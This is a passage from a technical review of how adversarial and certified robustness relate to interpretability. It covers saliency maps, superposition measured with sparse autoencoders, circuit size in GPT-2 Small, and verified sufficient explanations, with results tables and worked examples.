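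Wang and colleagues also checked whether the saliency maps highlighted the object in 1,500 photographs where people had drawn a box around it. The share of the map's total that fell inside the box rose from 47% for the ordinary network to 60% for the robust one. Two other measures of the overlap between the map's positive pixels and the box did not change.

### Certificate, loss, noise or architecture?

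A certificate is a proof about a finished network and cannot alter its gradients. The property it proves, or the training that makes the proof possible, could affect them. In the bound of Etmann and colleagues, a large distance to the boundary forces high alignment when the other terms are small. A large certified radius guarantees such a distance, but the bound applies in the same way to an uncertified network whose boundary is just as far away.

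A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not make gradients readable on its own either. Béthune and colleagues describe dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant, but this only multiplies the saliency map by a fixed number, so the map looks just as noisy as before. Any improvement must come from training under the constraint.

The evidence on noise is more direct. Wang and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to their ordinary network, averaging gradients over noisy copies of each image. This raised the share of the map inside the box from 47% to 55%, more than half the improvement that adversarial training gave the plain saliency map. The average is also the gradient of the network's smoothed scores, so smoothing helps even without robust training. Training on noise probably helps too. When Kaur and colleagues used one noisy copy per step instead of 20, their images were only slightly less developed,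 although fresh noise at each of the 300 steps would also have an averaging effect.

In 1-Lipschitz networks, it is harder to separate the effect of the loss from that of the architecture. Comparing Prach and Lampert's two CIFAR-10 networks, which shared an architecture but differed in one setting of the loss, would be a fairly clean test. If only the network with useful certificates had readable maps, the loss would be responsible, perhaps because it produces larger margins. If both networks had readable maps, the constrained architecture would be the more likely cause.

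## Do readable gradients make a network robust or show how it works?

Robust training tends to make gradients readable, so several groups have tested the reverse by training networks to have readable gradients and then attacking them. These networks resisted attack much better than ordinary ones, but none of the studies reports certificates, and some of the gain seems to come from smaller gradients. A readable gradient does not by itself prove that a network is robust, and it is weak evidence about how the network reaches its predictions.

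### What a gradient at one image can prove

A readable gradient at an image does not guarantee that the network is robust there. Suppose the right class leads its only rival by 1 at some image, and the gradient of this lead has length 1 and looks just like the object. If the network were linear, the decision boundary would be at distance 1. Now suppose we subtract from the lead a function that is zero within 0.001 of the image and rises smoothly to 3 at distance 0.002. The gradient at the image stays the same because the lead is unchanged within 0.001 of it, but the network now misclassifies every input at distance 0.002. One could make the same change at every training image at once.

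Ruling it out requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes. If it changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the lead at distance d is at least

M − G × d − λ × d²/2,

where M is the lead at the image and G is the length of the gradient there. With M = G = 1 and λ = 4, the lead stays positive up to a distance of 0.5. The formula depends on the gradient's length but not on its direction, so a gradient that looks like a cat guarantees no more than static of the same length.

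Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a contrived function, so networks with readable gradients might still turn out to be robust in practice.

### Training the direction of the gradient

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, added a term to the usual loss. The term is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the gradient of each class score and a target gradient. They trained the network only on unaltered images.

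The targets must be readable but can't come from a robust network, or the experiment would be circular. The simplest target is the difference between the image and a representative of the class, such as the average of all its training images. A more principled target, computed with a diffusion model, is the direction in which images of the class become more common, minus the direction in which images in general do. By Bayes' rule, this difference is the gradient of the true log-probability of the class given the image. Ganz and colleagues estimate both directions at a medium noise level, because with little noise the two almost coincide, and with a lot of noise the result has little to do with the particular image.

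They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. One of its attacks does not use gradients, which is important here because a method that reshapes gradients could mislead attacks that follow them. These are the results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, Euclidean radius 0.5 | Under attack, maximum-norm radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
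| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Class-average targets | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Diffusion-model targets | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, maximum norm | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

On CIFAR-100, the diffusion-model targets came close to adversarial training under the Euclidean attack (29.3% against 30.5%). On Tiny ImageNet, they raised accuracy under that attack from 2.4% to 25.2%. On STL, they did better than adversarial training (66.0% against 46.0%), but STL has only 5,000 training images and adversarial training is known to need a lot of data, so the comparison favours the diffusion-model targets. Giving the gradient term more weight made the gradients more readable and the networks more robust.

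The cosine does not depend on the gradient's length, so this method does not penalise length directly. Training could still have shortened the gradients relative to the lead, but Ganz and colleagues do not report the gradients' lengths.

Another possibility is that the targets help because they are consistent from image to image. If r is the average image of a class, the target at x is r − x, which points from x to r. A network whose gradients had these directions everywhere would score each class only by the distance from x to r. That score could not depend on the faint, irregular patterns that ordinary networks pick up, whether or not anyone could recognise anything in the average image.

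How readability is measured also matters. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) trained networks so that the gradient of the correct class's score matched the edges in the image. Under AutoAttack, this gave 60% of the robustness of the best adversarial training. Training a saliency map, built from the largest absolute gradient value at each pixel, to match the edges converged but did not produce a robust network. Taking absolute values discards the signs, so a map can trace an object's edges while the gradient still switches sign erratically from pixel to pixel.

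### Length or direction?

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, rewarded alignment between the gradient and a target map and penalised the gradient's length. Their main targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network. To separate the two effects, they ran a control that randomly shuffled each target's pixels, which made the target meaningless but kept the length penalty. In another control, they penalised the gradients of all the class scores without any targets.

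They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss, with 40 steps. This is a weaker test than AutoAttack. These are results for CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Euclidean, 80/255 | Maximum norm, 4/255 | Maximum norm, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Length penalty only | 85.4% | 59.0% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
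| Shuffled targets | 85.7% | 58.2% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 53.8% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 63.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial | 90.3% | 75.1% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

Under the Euclidean attack, shuffled targets gave almost nine tenths of the improvement from real maps, so most of that improvement probably came from shorter gradients. At 8/255 in the maximum norm, shuffled targets gave only about an eighth of the improvement from real maps. Shorter gradients cannot explain the rest, because the network trained with only a length penalty had shorter gradients than the one trained on real maps and was less robust. On MNIST, shuffling more of each target's pixels made the gradients shorter and the network less robust.

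The direction of the gradient therefore matters, but this experiment does not show that readability is the reason. The useful maps came from a robust network, and a new network trained on them may just be copying its behaviour. Maps from an ordinary network were no better than shuffled ones. Noack and colleagues reply that the new network was sometimes more robust than the one that supplied the maps. On MNIST, at a maximum-norm radius of 0.25, the new network classified 41.2% of images correctly under attack, compared with 32.1% for the robust network. At radius 0.2, however, the robust network did better, with 73.0% compared with 66.9%.

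Shorter gradients may even be why some saliency maps look clean. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) argues that adversarial training with a small maximum-norm radius amounts to penalising the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Such penalties tend to push many entries towards zero.

### Explanations that stay the same under attack

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, trained networks whose explanations change little when an attacker alters the input. They used class activation maps, which divide a class's score among the regions of an image so that the entries add up to the score, apart from a fixed factor. They prove that an attack cannot succeed without changing these maps. Leaving out the fixed factor, the argument is as follows:

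1. Since the entries of a map add up to the score, their absolute changes add up to at least the change in the score.
2. To change the prediction, the rival class has to catch up with the right one, so the fall in one score and the rise in the other must together be at least as large as the original lead.
3. The total change in the two maps is therefore at least the lead. If the right class leads by 4, the maps must change by at least 4.

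A certificate would be a proof that the maps change by less than a set amount throughout a neighbourhood. Boopathy and colleagues instead use an attack to search for the largest change, which the attack may miss, and they report no certified accuracy.

The theorem holds whether or not anyone can read the maps. It holds even for a "map" with a single entry equal to the score, where it only means that an attack has to change the scores. Penalising changes in the maps also penalises changes in the scores, much as limiting the gradient's length does, and this could explain the robustness without interpretability playing any part. The results fit this explanation. On MNIST at radius 0.3, penalising changes in the maps of all classes gave 79% accuracy under attack, while penalising changes in only the correct class's map gave 12.5%, perhaps because this does not stop another class's score from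 rising.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, two versions of the method reached 27% and 29% accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack, compared with 17% for adversarial training. These figures come from only 200 test images, so by Hoeffding's inequality each has a margin of error of about 9.6 points. The attack may also have missed some adversarial examples. On a reduced version of ImageNet, an undefended network's accuracy rose from 3% to 4% when the radius grew from 6/255 to 8/255. A larger radius only gives an attacker more choices, so accuracy could not rise on the same images if the attack always found the worst input.

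### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it correctly describes what the network used. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water, which looks wrong to a person. A map that highlights the boat would be plausible but misleading. Comparing a map with boxes or maps that people have drawn measures its plausibility.

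Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, warn against judging a saliency map by its sharpness. They cite a proof that two popular methods, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, produce sharp maps by partly reconstructing the input image, which is unrelated to the network's decision.

They therefore tested gradients by removing pixels. They took networks trained on CIFAR-10 against attacks of different strengths and ranked the pixels of every image by the gradient of the loss. They then replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels with a constant value, trained new networks on the altered images and measured test accuracy. Without retraining, accuracy might fall just because partly blanked images are unfamiliar to the network. If the ranking is good, removing the top pixels should reduce accuracy more than removing random ones, and removing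 the bottom pixels should reduce it less.

Gradients generally did better on both tests when the network was trained against stronger attacks. The plain gradient of networks trained against Euclidean attacks did not follow this trend when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed. Multiplying the gradient by the input ranked the pixels better than the gradient alone.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes gradients reflect the network's internal representation better. But their test measures how useful pixels are to a new network, and the original network may have used different ones. Suppose every image shows its object twice, and the original network looks only at the left copy. A faithful map marks the left copy, but removing that copy hardly lowers the new network's accuracy, because it can learn from the right one. A map that marks both copies scores better, even though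 the original network ignores the right copy.

#### The trade-off with accuracy

Networks with higher test accuracy scored lower on these tests, with the same exception as before. Kim and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. However, they varied the strength of the attack used in training, which affects both, so the pattern does not show that better gradients themselves reduce accuracy.

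Ganz and colleagues ran more direct experiments, training networks for readable gradients without any adversarial attack. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet lost 15 points of clean accuracy, but their vision transformer improved from 80.5% to 85.8%. They suggest that the gradient term usefully constrained the transformer, a flexible network with little training data. Whether training for readable gradients lowers clean accuracy therefore seems to depend on the network.

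### What people make of the maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate saliency maps from three kinds of network. One was trained ordinarily, one was trained adversarially, and the third was trained adversarially with an added layer that blurs its internal feature maps. The students saw maps for 20 images, half from FashionMNIST and half from CIFAR-10, without knowing which network each map came from. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

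Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness separately, by removing the pixels that a map ranks highest and recording how quickly the same network's accuracy falls. A higher score means a more faithful map.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Faithfulness, FashionMNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
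| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Clean accuracy, FashionMNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

Adversarial training raised both ratings by about one point out of five, while faithfulness hardly changed and was slightly lower on FashionMNIST. The students also trusted the adversarially trained networks' classifications more, although these networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on clean images. They called the ordinary network's maps "too noisy", which suggests that they were responding to how the maps looked. Ratings like these measure plausibility. Researchers could test whether the maps help people understand a network by asking them to predict its output on new images, or to spot its mistakes, with and without the maps.

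The maps of adversarially trained networks changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the image. But on another measure of stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the network's scores, adversarial training gave worse results on all three datasets they tested. This may be because robust networks' scores change less, which makes the ratio larger, rather than because the maps are less stable.

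### Beyond images

The experiments described so far all use images, where a gradient has an obvious visual form. Noack and colleagues cite work by Prasad Chalasani and colleagues as finding that adversarial training also makes gradients more interpretable for tabular data. But the gradient for a table depends on the units. Suppose a loan model's score rises by 0.01 for each year of age and by 0.00002 for each dollar of income. Age has the larger gradient, but if income is recorded in thousands of dollars, its gradient becomes 0.02 and the order reverses. What counts as a small input change also depends on the units, so both robustness and readability depend on how the columns are scaled.

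In text, a gradient usually contains nothing a person can recognise. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, and the gradient describes the effect of changing those numbers slightly, but most such changes do not lead to any other word. One can highlight the important words by adding up the gradient's size for each, but this discards its direction, which is what Ganz and colleagues trained. Their results on images therefore give little indication of whether a similar method would work for text.

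## Does robustness simplify what a network represents inside?

A gradient describes how a network's scores respond to its input, but it doesn't show what the layers in between represent. Some researchers who study those layers suspect that adversarial examples and hard-to-read units both arise because a layer stores more features (properties of the input, such as fur or a curved edge) than it has dimensions. Adversarial training reduces this crowding in small artificial models, but in larger networks it can reduce or increase the number of features. All of this evidence comes from networks without robustness certificates.

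### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units but has to represent three features, whose strengths are x₁, x₂ and x₃. It can give each feature a direction: (1, 0) for the first, (0, 1) for the second and (0.71, −0.71) for the third. The layer's activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Later layers can read a feature by taking the product of the activation and the feature's direction:

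- reading 1 = x₁ + 0.71x₃
- reading 2 = x₂ − 0.71x₃
- reading 3 = x₃ + 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂

This arrangement is called superposition, and the unwanted terms are called interference. If only one feature is present at a time, its reading is still the largest, so superposition works well for features that rarely occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn such arrangements when most features are absent from most inputs, and that an attacker can exploit the interference.

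Suppose three features have strengths 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and a classifier picks the feature with the largest reading. It correctly picks feature 2. Raising feature 3 by 0.07 raises reading 1 by 0.05 and lowers reading 2 by 0.05. If the attacker also raises feature 1 by 0.05 and lowers feature 2 by 0.05, readings 1 and 2 both become 0.5. A slightly larger push makes the classifier pick feature 1, even though feature 2 is still stronger, at about 0.55 compared with 0.45 for feature 1.

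The whole change has a Euclidean length of 0.1. Without the overlap, the attacker would need a change of length 0.14, which would really make feature 1 as strong as feature 2. Superposition therefore lowers the largest possible certified radius at this input from 0.14 to 0.1.

The direction of the overlap also matters. If the third feature had the direction (0.71, 0.71), increasing it would raise readings 1 and 2 equally, so this would not help the attacker switch between them.

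### Superposition as a cause of adversarial examples

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. They offer four lines of evidence:

- In theory, superposition could explain several known facts. For example, attacks may look like noise because they push many unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target. Adversarial training may lower accuracy because a network with less superposition can store fewer features.
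- In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changes robustness.
- In toy models, adversarial training reduces superposition.
- In an 18-layer ResNet, adversarial training also seems to reduce it.

The toy models in Gorton and Lewis compress 100 features into 20 units and are trained to reconstruct all 100. Gorton and Lewis measure superposition by adding up the squared weights and dividing by the number of units. Each learned feature's direction has a length of about 1, so this gives the number of learned features per dimension. A value above 1 means superposition, as with the three features in two dimensions, which score 1.5.

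Researchers trained 30 ordinary models, varying how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition. They then attacked each model with a change to its input equal to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

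Making features rarer also changes the data on which the models are tested. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make models with more superposition look less vulnerable, which would hide the effect rather than create it. Their adversarial training experiment avoids the problem because it compares models trained on the same kind of data. At a given rarity, adversarially trained models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than ordinary ones. In the pair they examined closely, average interference was twice as high in the ordinary model. But the adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, which suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

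#### Measuring superposition in a real network

Nobody knows exactly which features a ResNet represents, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation from only a few of them. More superposition should make reconstruction harder, because there are more features to cover and more of them are active at once.

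Gorton and Lewis compared an ordinary ResNet with three adversarially trained on ImageNet at Euclidean radii of 1, 3 and 5. None of the networks had certified robustness. When the autoencoder could use 8, 16 or 32 dictionary entries per activation, it reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. They say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error.

A loss of information could make a layer easier to reconstruct from a dictionary. If every unit in a layer carried the same signal, a single dictionary entry would reconstruct the layer perfectly, but the layer would represent almost nothing. Accuracy on clean inputs would help distinguish a better-organised representation from one that has lost information, but it is not reported for these networks.

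In the last stage of the network, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active dictionary entries from 126 on clean images to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase would be expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features, although an autoencoder may need more entries for any unfamiliar activation.

No one has found a way to change superposition in a real network without changing anything else. The ResNet experiment therefore tests only how robust training affects the representation, and cannot show that superposition made the ordinary network fragile.

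### Which features overlap

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) derive the best attack from how the features are arranged. An attacker cannot work out what to change from the amount of superposition. The study used ordinary training throughout, without adversarial training or certificates.

Their toy classifier resembles the three-feature example. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has fewer units than classes. Because they know the rule, they can recompute the right answer after each attack and count only attacks that leave that answer unchanged.

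They prove that the most efficient attack changes each input in proportion to the dot product of that input's direction and the difference between the two classes' directions. In the three-feature example, switching from class 2 to class 1 gives a difference of (1, −1) and dot products of 1, −1 and 1.41, which match the proportions of the attack described earlier (0.05, −0.05 and 0.07). A standard attack that followed the gradient found nearly the same changes (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97).

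In networks with as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With two units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Superposition may not explain all of that drop, because adding classes also brings the nearest competing class closer.

The theory also helps explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. When features in the data occurred independently, networks trained from different starting points arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks carried over. When features were strongly correlated, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks carried over.

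#### Widening the last layer

To test the theory on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than its source and target. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.16 when the layer had ten dimensions. Part of the higher correlation follows from the layer's design, because two numbers determine all ten scores when the layer has two dimensions.

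Giving the last layer ten dimensions reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but hardly made the network more robust. At a maximum-norm radius of 2/255, accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability is not just a symptom of low capacity, and they conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. The same figures also show that removing most of the overlap in the last layer is not enough to make a network robust. The remaining weakness could come from superposition in earlier layers or from something else.

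### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training sometimes increases the number of features in a network. This suggests that superposition is not the main cause of vulnerability, because if it were, adversarial training should reduce superposition in every network.

They measure each dictionary entry's share of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder. If the shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, the number of effective features is

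F = exp(−∑ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has a 70% share and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The level of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer, so in a layer with two units it is 2 in the first case and about 1.3 in the second.

Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained networks of several kinds and sizes, again without certificates. The effect depended on how hard the task was relative to the network's capacity:

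- On tasks with two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, in some cases doubling it. On tasks with ten classes it often reduced the number, by up to 60%.
- Single-layer MNIST networks with eight units lost features on every task. Those with 512 units gained features, even with ten classes.
- In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the last layers had up to four times as many. When the network was a quarter as wide, the growth in the last layers disappeared.

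They suggest that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attack, while a network without it has to drop some features. This might reconcile their ResNet results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of ten. The two groups also measured different things, so their results may conflict less than they seem to.

Bereska and colleagues say their results contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, but more effective features need not mean more overlap. A wide layer can add features without overlap as long as it has fewer features than units. F also rises if the same features become more equally active. In the example with four features, this raises F from 2.6 to 4 without changing the features' directions. Their results do rule out the simpler claim that robust networks always represent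 fewer features.

### What the dropped features were worth

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) looks at which features disappear, using the same kind of toy model as Gorton and Lewis. A smaller sum of squared weights could mean that the model has shortened all its features' directions instead of removing any, so Elimadi counts a feature as dropped only if its direction has a length below 0.01. Adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four levels of rarity tested, which Elimadi chose because the difference appears there. Both kinds of model drop most features when features are common and keep all of them when features are very rare.

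The dropped features also had higher interference than the ones the models kept. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Elimadi rescaled the directions before comparing them. A direction shorter than 0.01 hardly interferes with anything in the model, however much it overlaps with other directions once rescaled to full length. The printed formula also compares the 20 units with each other instead of the 100 features, presumably by mistake.

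A second experiment used 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the strong ones 30 times as large. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of rarity, while the ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels. The experiment's design made this result likely. The attacker's budget was 10% of the average input length, which is about 1 or slightly more, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase or invent many weak features at once, so the model gained little by trying to reconstruct them.

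Dropping the 70 weak features barely affected this model's performance, since they carry less than 0.3% of the total squared signal. In classification, weak features can matter much more, as they did in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues and in Prach and Lampert's experiments on CIFAR-10. A network that drops such features may be easier to describe partly because it represents less information about its inputs. Gorton and Lewis likewise expect a trade-off, since superposition lets a small network do some of what a larger one can.

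### Fewer features and smaller circuits

A layer with fewer features is not necessarily part of a simpler computation, even if no useful information is lost. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) examines the two kinds of simplicity separately by comparing versions of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. All the versions started from the same trained model and continued training on the same text. One was trained normally and the others adversarially, with an attack that slightly shifted the numbers representing each word or word fragment. None of them had robustness certificates.

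The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The ordinary version gave the right name the higher probability 99.6% of the time, and the most robust version did so 99.4% of the time. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the robust version's activations with 2.7% less error than the ordinary version's, and 1,196 of its dictionary entries were active on the task, compared with 1,612 for the ordinary version.

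Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind each version's answers, a small set of connections that reproduces the behaviour. The method ranks the model's 32,491 connections by estimated importance, keeps the top ones, and gives the rest the values they would have if the names were swapped. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the gap between the normal and swapped scores that it recovers. For example, if the right name's lead is 3 normally and −3 after the swap, a circuit that gives a lead of 2.4 recovers 5.4 out of 6, or 90%.

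| Faithfulness required | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, ordinary version | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Connections, adversarially trained version | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The robust version had fewer active features throughout, but its circuit was smaller only at 90% faithfulness and above. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, each roughly double the last, so circuits that tied at 1,000 may still differ in size. The advantage at high faithfulness also appeared in the three other adversarially trained versions that passed Elimadi's checks, and in a pair trained on different text.

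Accuracy on the names task hardly changed, so the smaller circuit is the best evidence so far that robust training can simplify a computation without removing the behaviour. However, this evidence comes from one easy task, and the smaller circuit still has 2,000 connections, far more than a person can follow.

On a second task, the models had to complete a range of years with a later year. The robust version again had fewer active features (360 compared with 563), but it also scored lower (0.442 compared with 0.671), so it may have fewer features simply because it is worse at the task.

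Less overlap might help more with explaining a whole network than with explaining one task, though Elimadi's circuits do not test this. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard interference in the weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to reasoning about a model more broadly.

### What might differ in certified networks

No published study appears to have measured superposition, dropped features or circuit size in a certifiably trained network. The results from adversarial training may not carry over, because certified training restricts the weights in other ways.

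IBP, for example, can penalise overlap that no attacker can use. In the harmless arrangement from the beginning, feature 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71). If each feature can move by ε, the difference between readings 1 and 2 can change by at most 2ε, because feature 3 cancels out. IBP bounds the two units separately, each with a radius of 1.7ε, so it allows a change of 3.4ε. Training with IBP might therefore reduce superposition further than adversarial training does. It also lowers accuracy much more, so researchers would have to check whether a network with fewer features had become simpler or had only learned less.

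Gorton and Lewis's measure cannot detect superposition in networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. If a layer has m units and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, its squared weights add up to at most m, so the measure never exceeds one feature per dimension. In the three-feature example, dividing every direction by √2 gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of 1 and lowers the measure from 1.5 to 0.75, but the angles between the features stay the same. Bereska and colleagues' effective features measure does not depend on the overall scale of the activations, so it would be easier to compare across certified and ordinary networks, but it does not measure the angles either.

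## Can a robustness proof serve as an explanation?

Saliency maps and circuits usually come without proof that they describe the network correctly. The programs that prove robustness can also provide a different kind of explanation, by proving that a list of input features is enough to determine the prediction. The meaning of such a proof depends on how far the other features may vary, and the list can be empty for a very robust network.

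### Robustness with some features held fixed

A robustness certificate proves that the prediction holds when every feature can vary. For a sufficient explanation, the prediction must hold when some features are fixed and the rest can vary, so a verifier can check it too, as Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*. In the maximum norm, an ordinary verifier can do this using a box of inputs that has zero width along the fixed features.

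Suppose a model computes the score 3a + b + c, and a positive score gives the class. At the input (1, 1, 1) the score is 5. If each feature may vary by 1.5, its lowest value is −0.5:

- Fixing a alone keeps the score at 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 or more, so {a} is sufficient.
- Fixing b and c keeps it at −1.5 + 1 + 1 = 0.5 or more, so {b, c} is sufficient too.
- Fixing only b, or only c, lets it fall to −1.5 + 1 − 0.5 = −1, which is not enough.

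Both {a} and {b, c} are minimal, since neither contains a smaller sufficient set. The proof gives no reason to prefer either, although {b, c} leaves out the feature that contributes 3 of the 5 points.

If the features may vary by only 0.9, the score cannot fall below 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5, and nothing needs to be fixed. The minimal explanations for this one prediction change several times as the radius grows:

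| Radius | Minimal sufficient explanations |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | the empty set |
| 1 to 1.25 | {a}, {b} or {c} |
| 1.25 to 1.67 | {a} or {b, c} |
| 1.67 to 2.5 | {a} |
| 2.5 to 5 | {a, b} or {a, c} |
| 5 or more | {a, b, c} |

A set of input features is a sufficient explanation if fixing them guarantees the prediction when the other features change within a given radius. Within a model's certified radius, the prediction holds without fixing any features, so the empty set is always sufficient. Greater robustness therefore tends to shorten these explanations until they contain no features. A classifier that gives every input the same class has an empty explanation at any radius, so a short explanation is stronger evidence of robustness than of a computation that people can follow.

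An explanation is informative only if the chosen radius is larger than the certified radius at that input, but not so large that nearly every feature has to be fixed. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) explained convolutional networks at larger radii than those used in training, for example 0.25 instead of 0.2 on MNIST. They also compared two small networks on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. The wider network's explanations averaged 287 pixels, compared with 352 for the narrower one, even though its radius was twice as large. They took this as a sign that the wider network was more robust, but it does not show that the wider network is easier to understand.

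### Removing features one at a time

The basic algorithm starts from the full set of features, which is trivially sufficient, and shrinks it:

1. Free one feature, along with any features freed earlier.
2. Run the verifier on the resulting box.
3. If it proves that the prediction cannot change, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Repeat until every feature has had one turn.

If the verifier always reaches an answer, the resulting set of fixed features is minimal. Freeing more features only makes the proof harder, so a feature that had to stay fixed when it was tested must also stay fixed later.

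The result depends on the order in which features are tried, so it may still be larger than necessary. In the example with radius 1.5, trying b and c first gives {a}, while trying a first gives {b, c}. The number of verifier runs needed to find the smallest explanation can grow exponentially with the number of features.

Bassan and colleagues avoid this for neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each take a single feature. This makes it possible to calculate separately how far each feature could lower the score. In the example, these amounts are 4.5 for a and 1.5 each for b and c. Freeing the features with the smallest amounts first, as long as the total stays below 5, frees b and c and leaves {a}, the smallest explanation. Once the features are sorted by these amounts, the number of verifier runs needed for the search grows only with the logarithm of the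 number of features. In an ordinary network, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so the amounts cannot be added in this way.

### The cost of verified explanations

De Palma and colleagues made the basic algorithm faster for ordinary ReLU networks. Their program tests features in groups and halves a group when the proof fails. After the proof first fails for a single feature, the program tests the remaining features one at a time. It also reuses the case splits from one verifier run in the next, and starts each search for a counterexample where the last one ended. For a traffic-sign network with two hidden layers of 50 units, the time per image fell from 688 seconds to 30.

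On larger networks the verifier often runs out of time. Programs usually then hold the undecided feature fixed, which is safe but makes the explanation longer. With a limit of 60 seconds per run, explaining one image for a seven-layer convolutional network took four hours on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. The program found no counterexamples, so every pixel in the explanation was there only because the verifier had timed out.

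De Palma and colleagues instead leave undecided pixels free while they test later ones. This gives the search more room to find counterexamples, and it divides the explanation into pixels with a counterexample and pixels that remain undecided. These are their average results with the faster program:

| Network | ReLU units | Dataset and radius | Pixels in explanation | With a counterexample | Time per image |
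|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 | 20 | MNIST, 0.1 | 71 | – | 21 s |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | MNIST, 0.2 | 83 | – | 48 s |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 204 | – | 14 s |
| Three-layer convolutional | 24,600 | MNIST, 0.25 | 255 | 160 | 10 min |
| Three-layer convolutional | 24,600 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 462 | 210 | 19 min |
| Seven-layer convolutional | 230,000 | MNIST, 0.25 | 457 | 207 | 74 min |
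| Seven-layer convolutional | 230,000 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 733 | 467 | 109 min |

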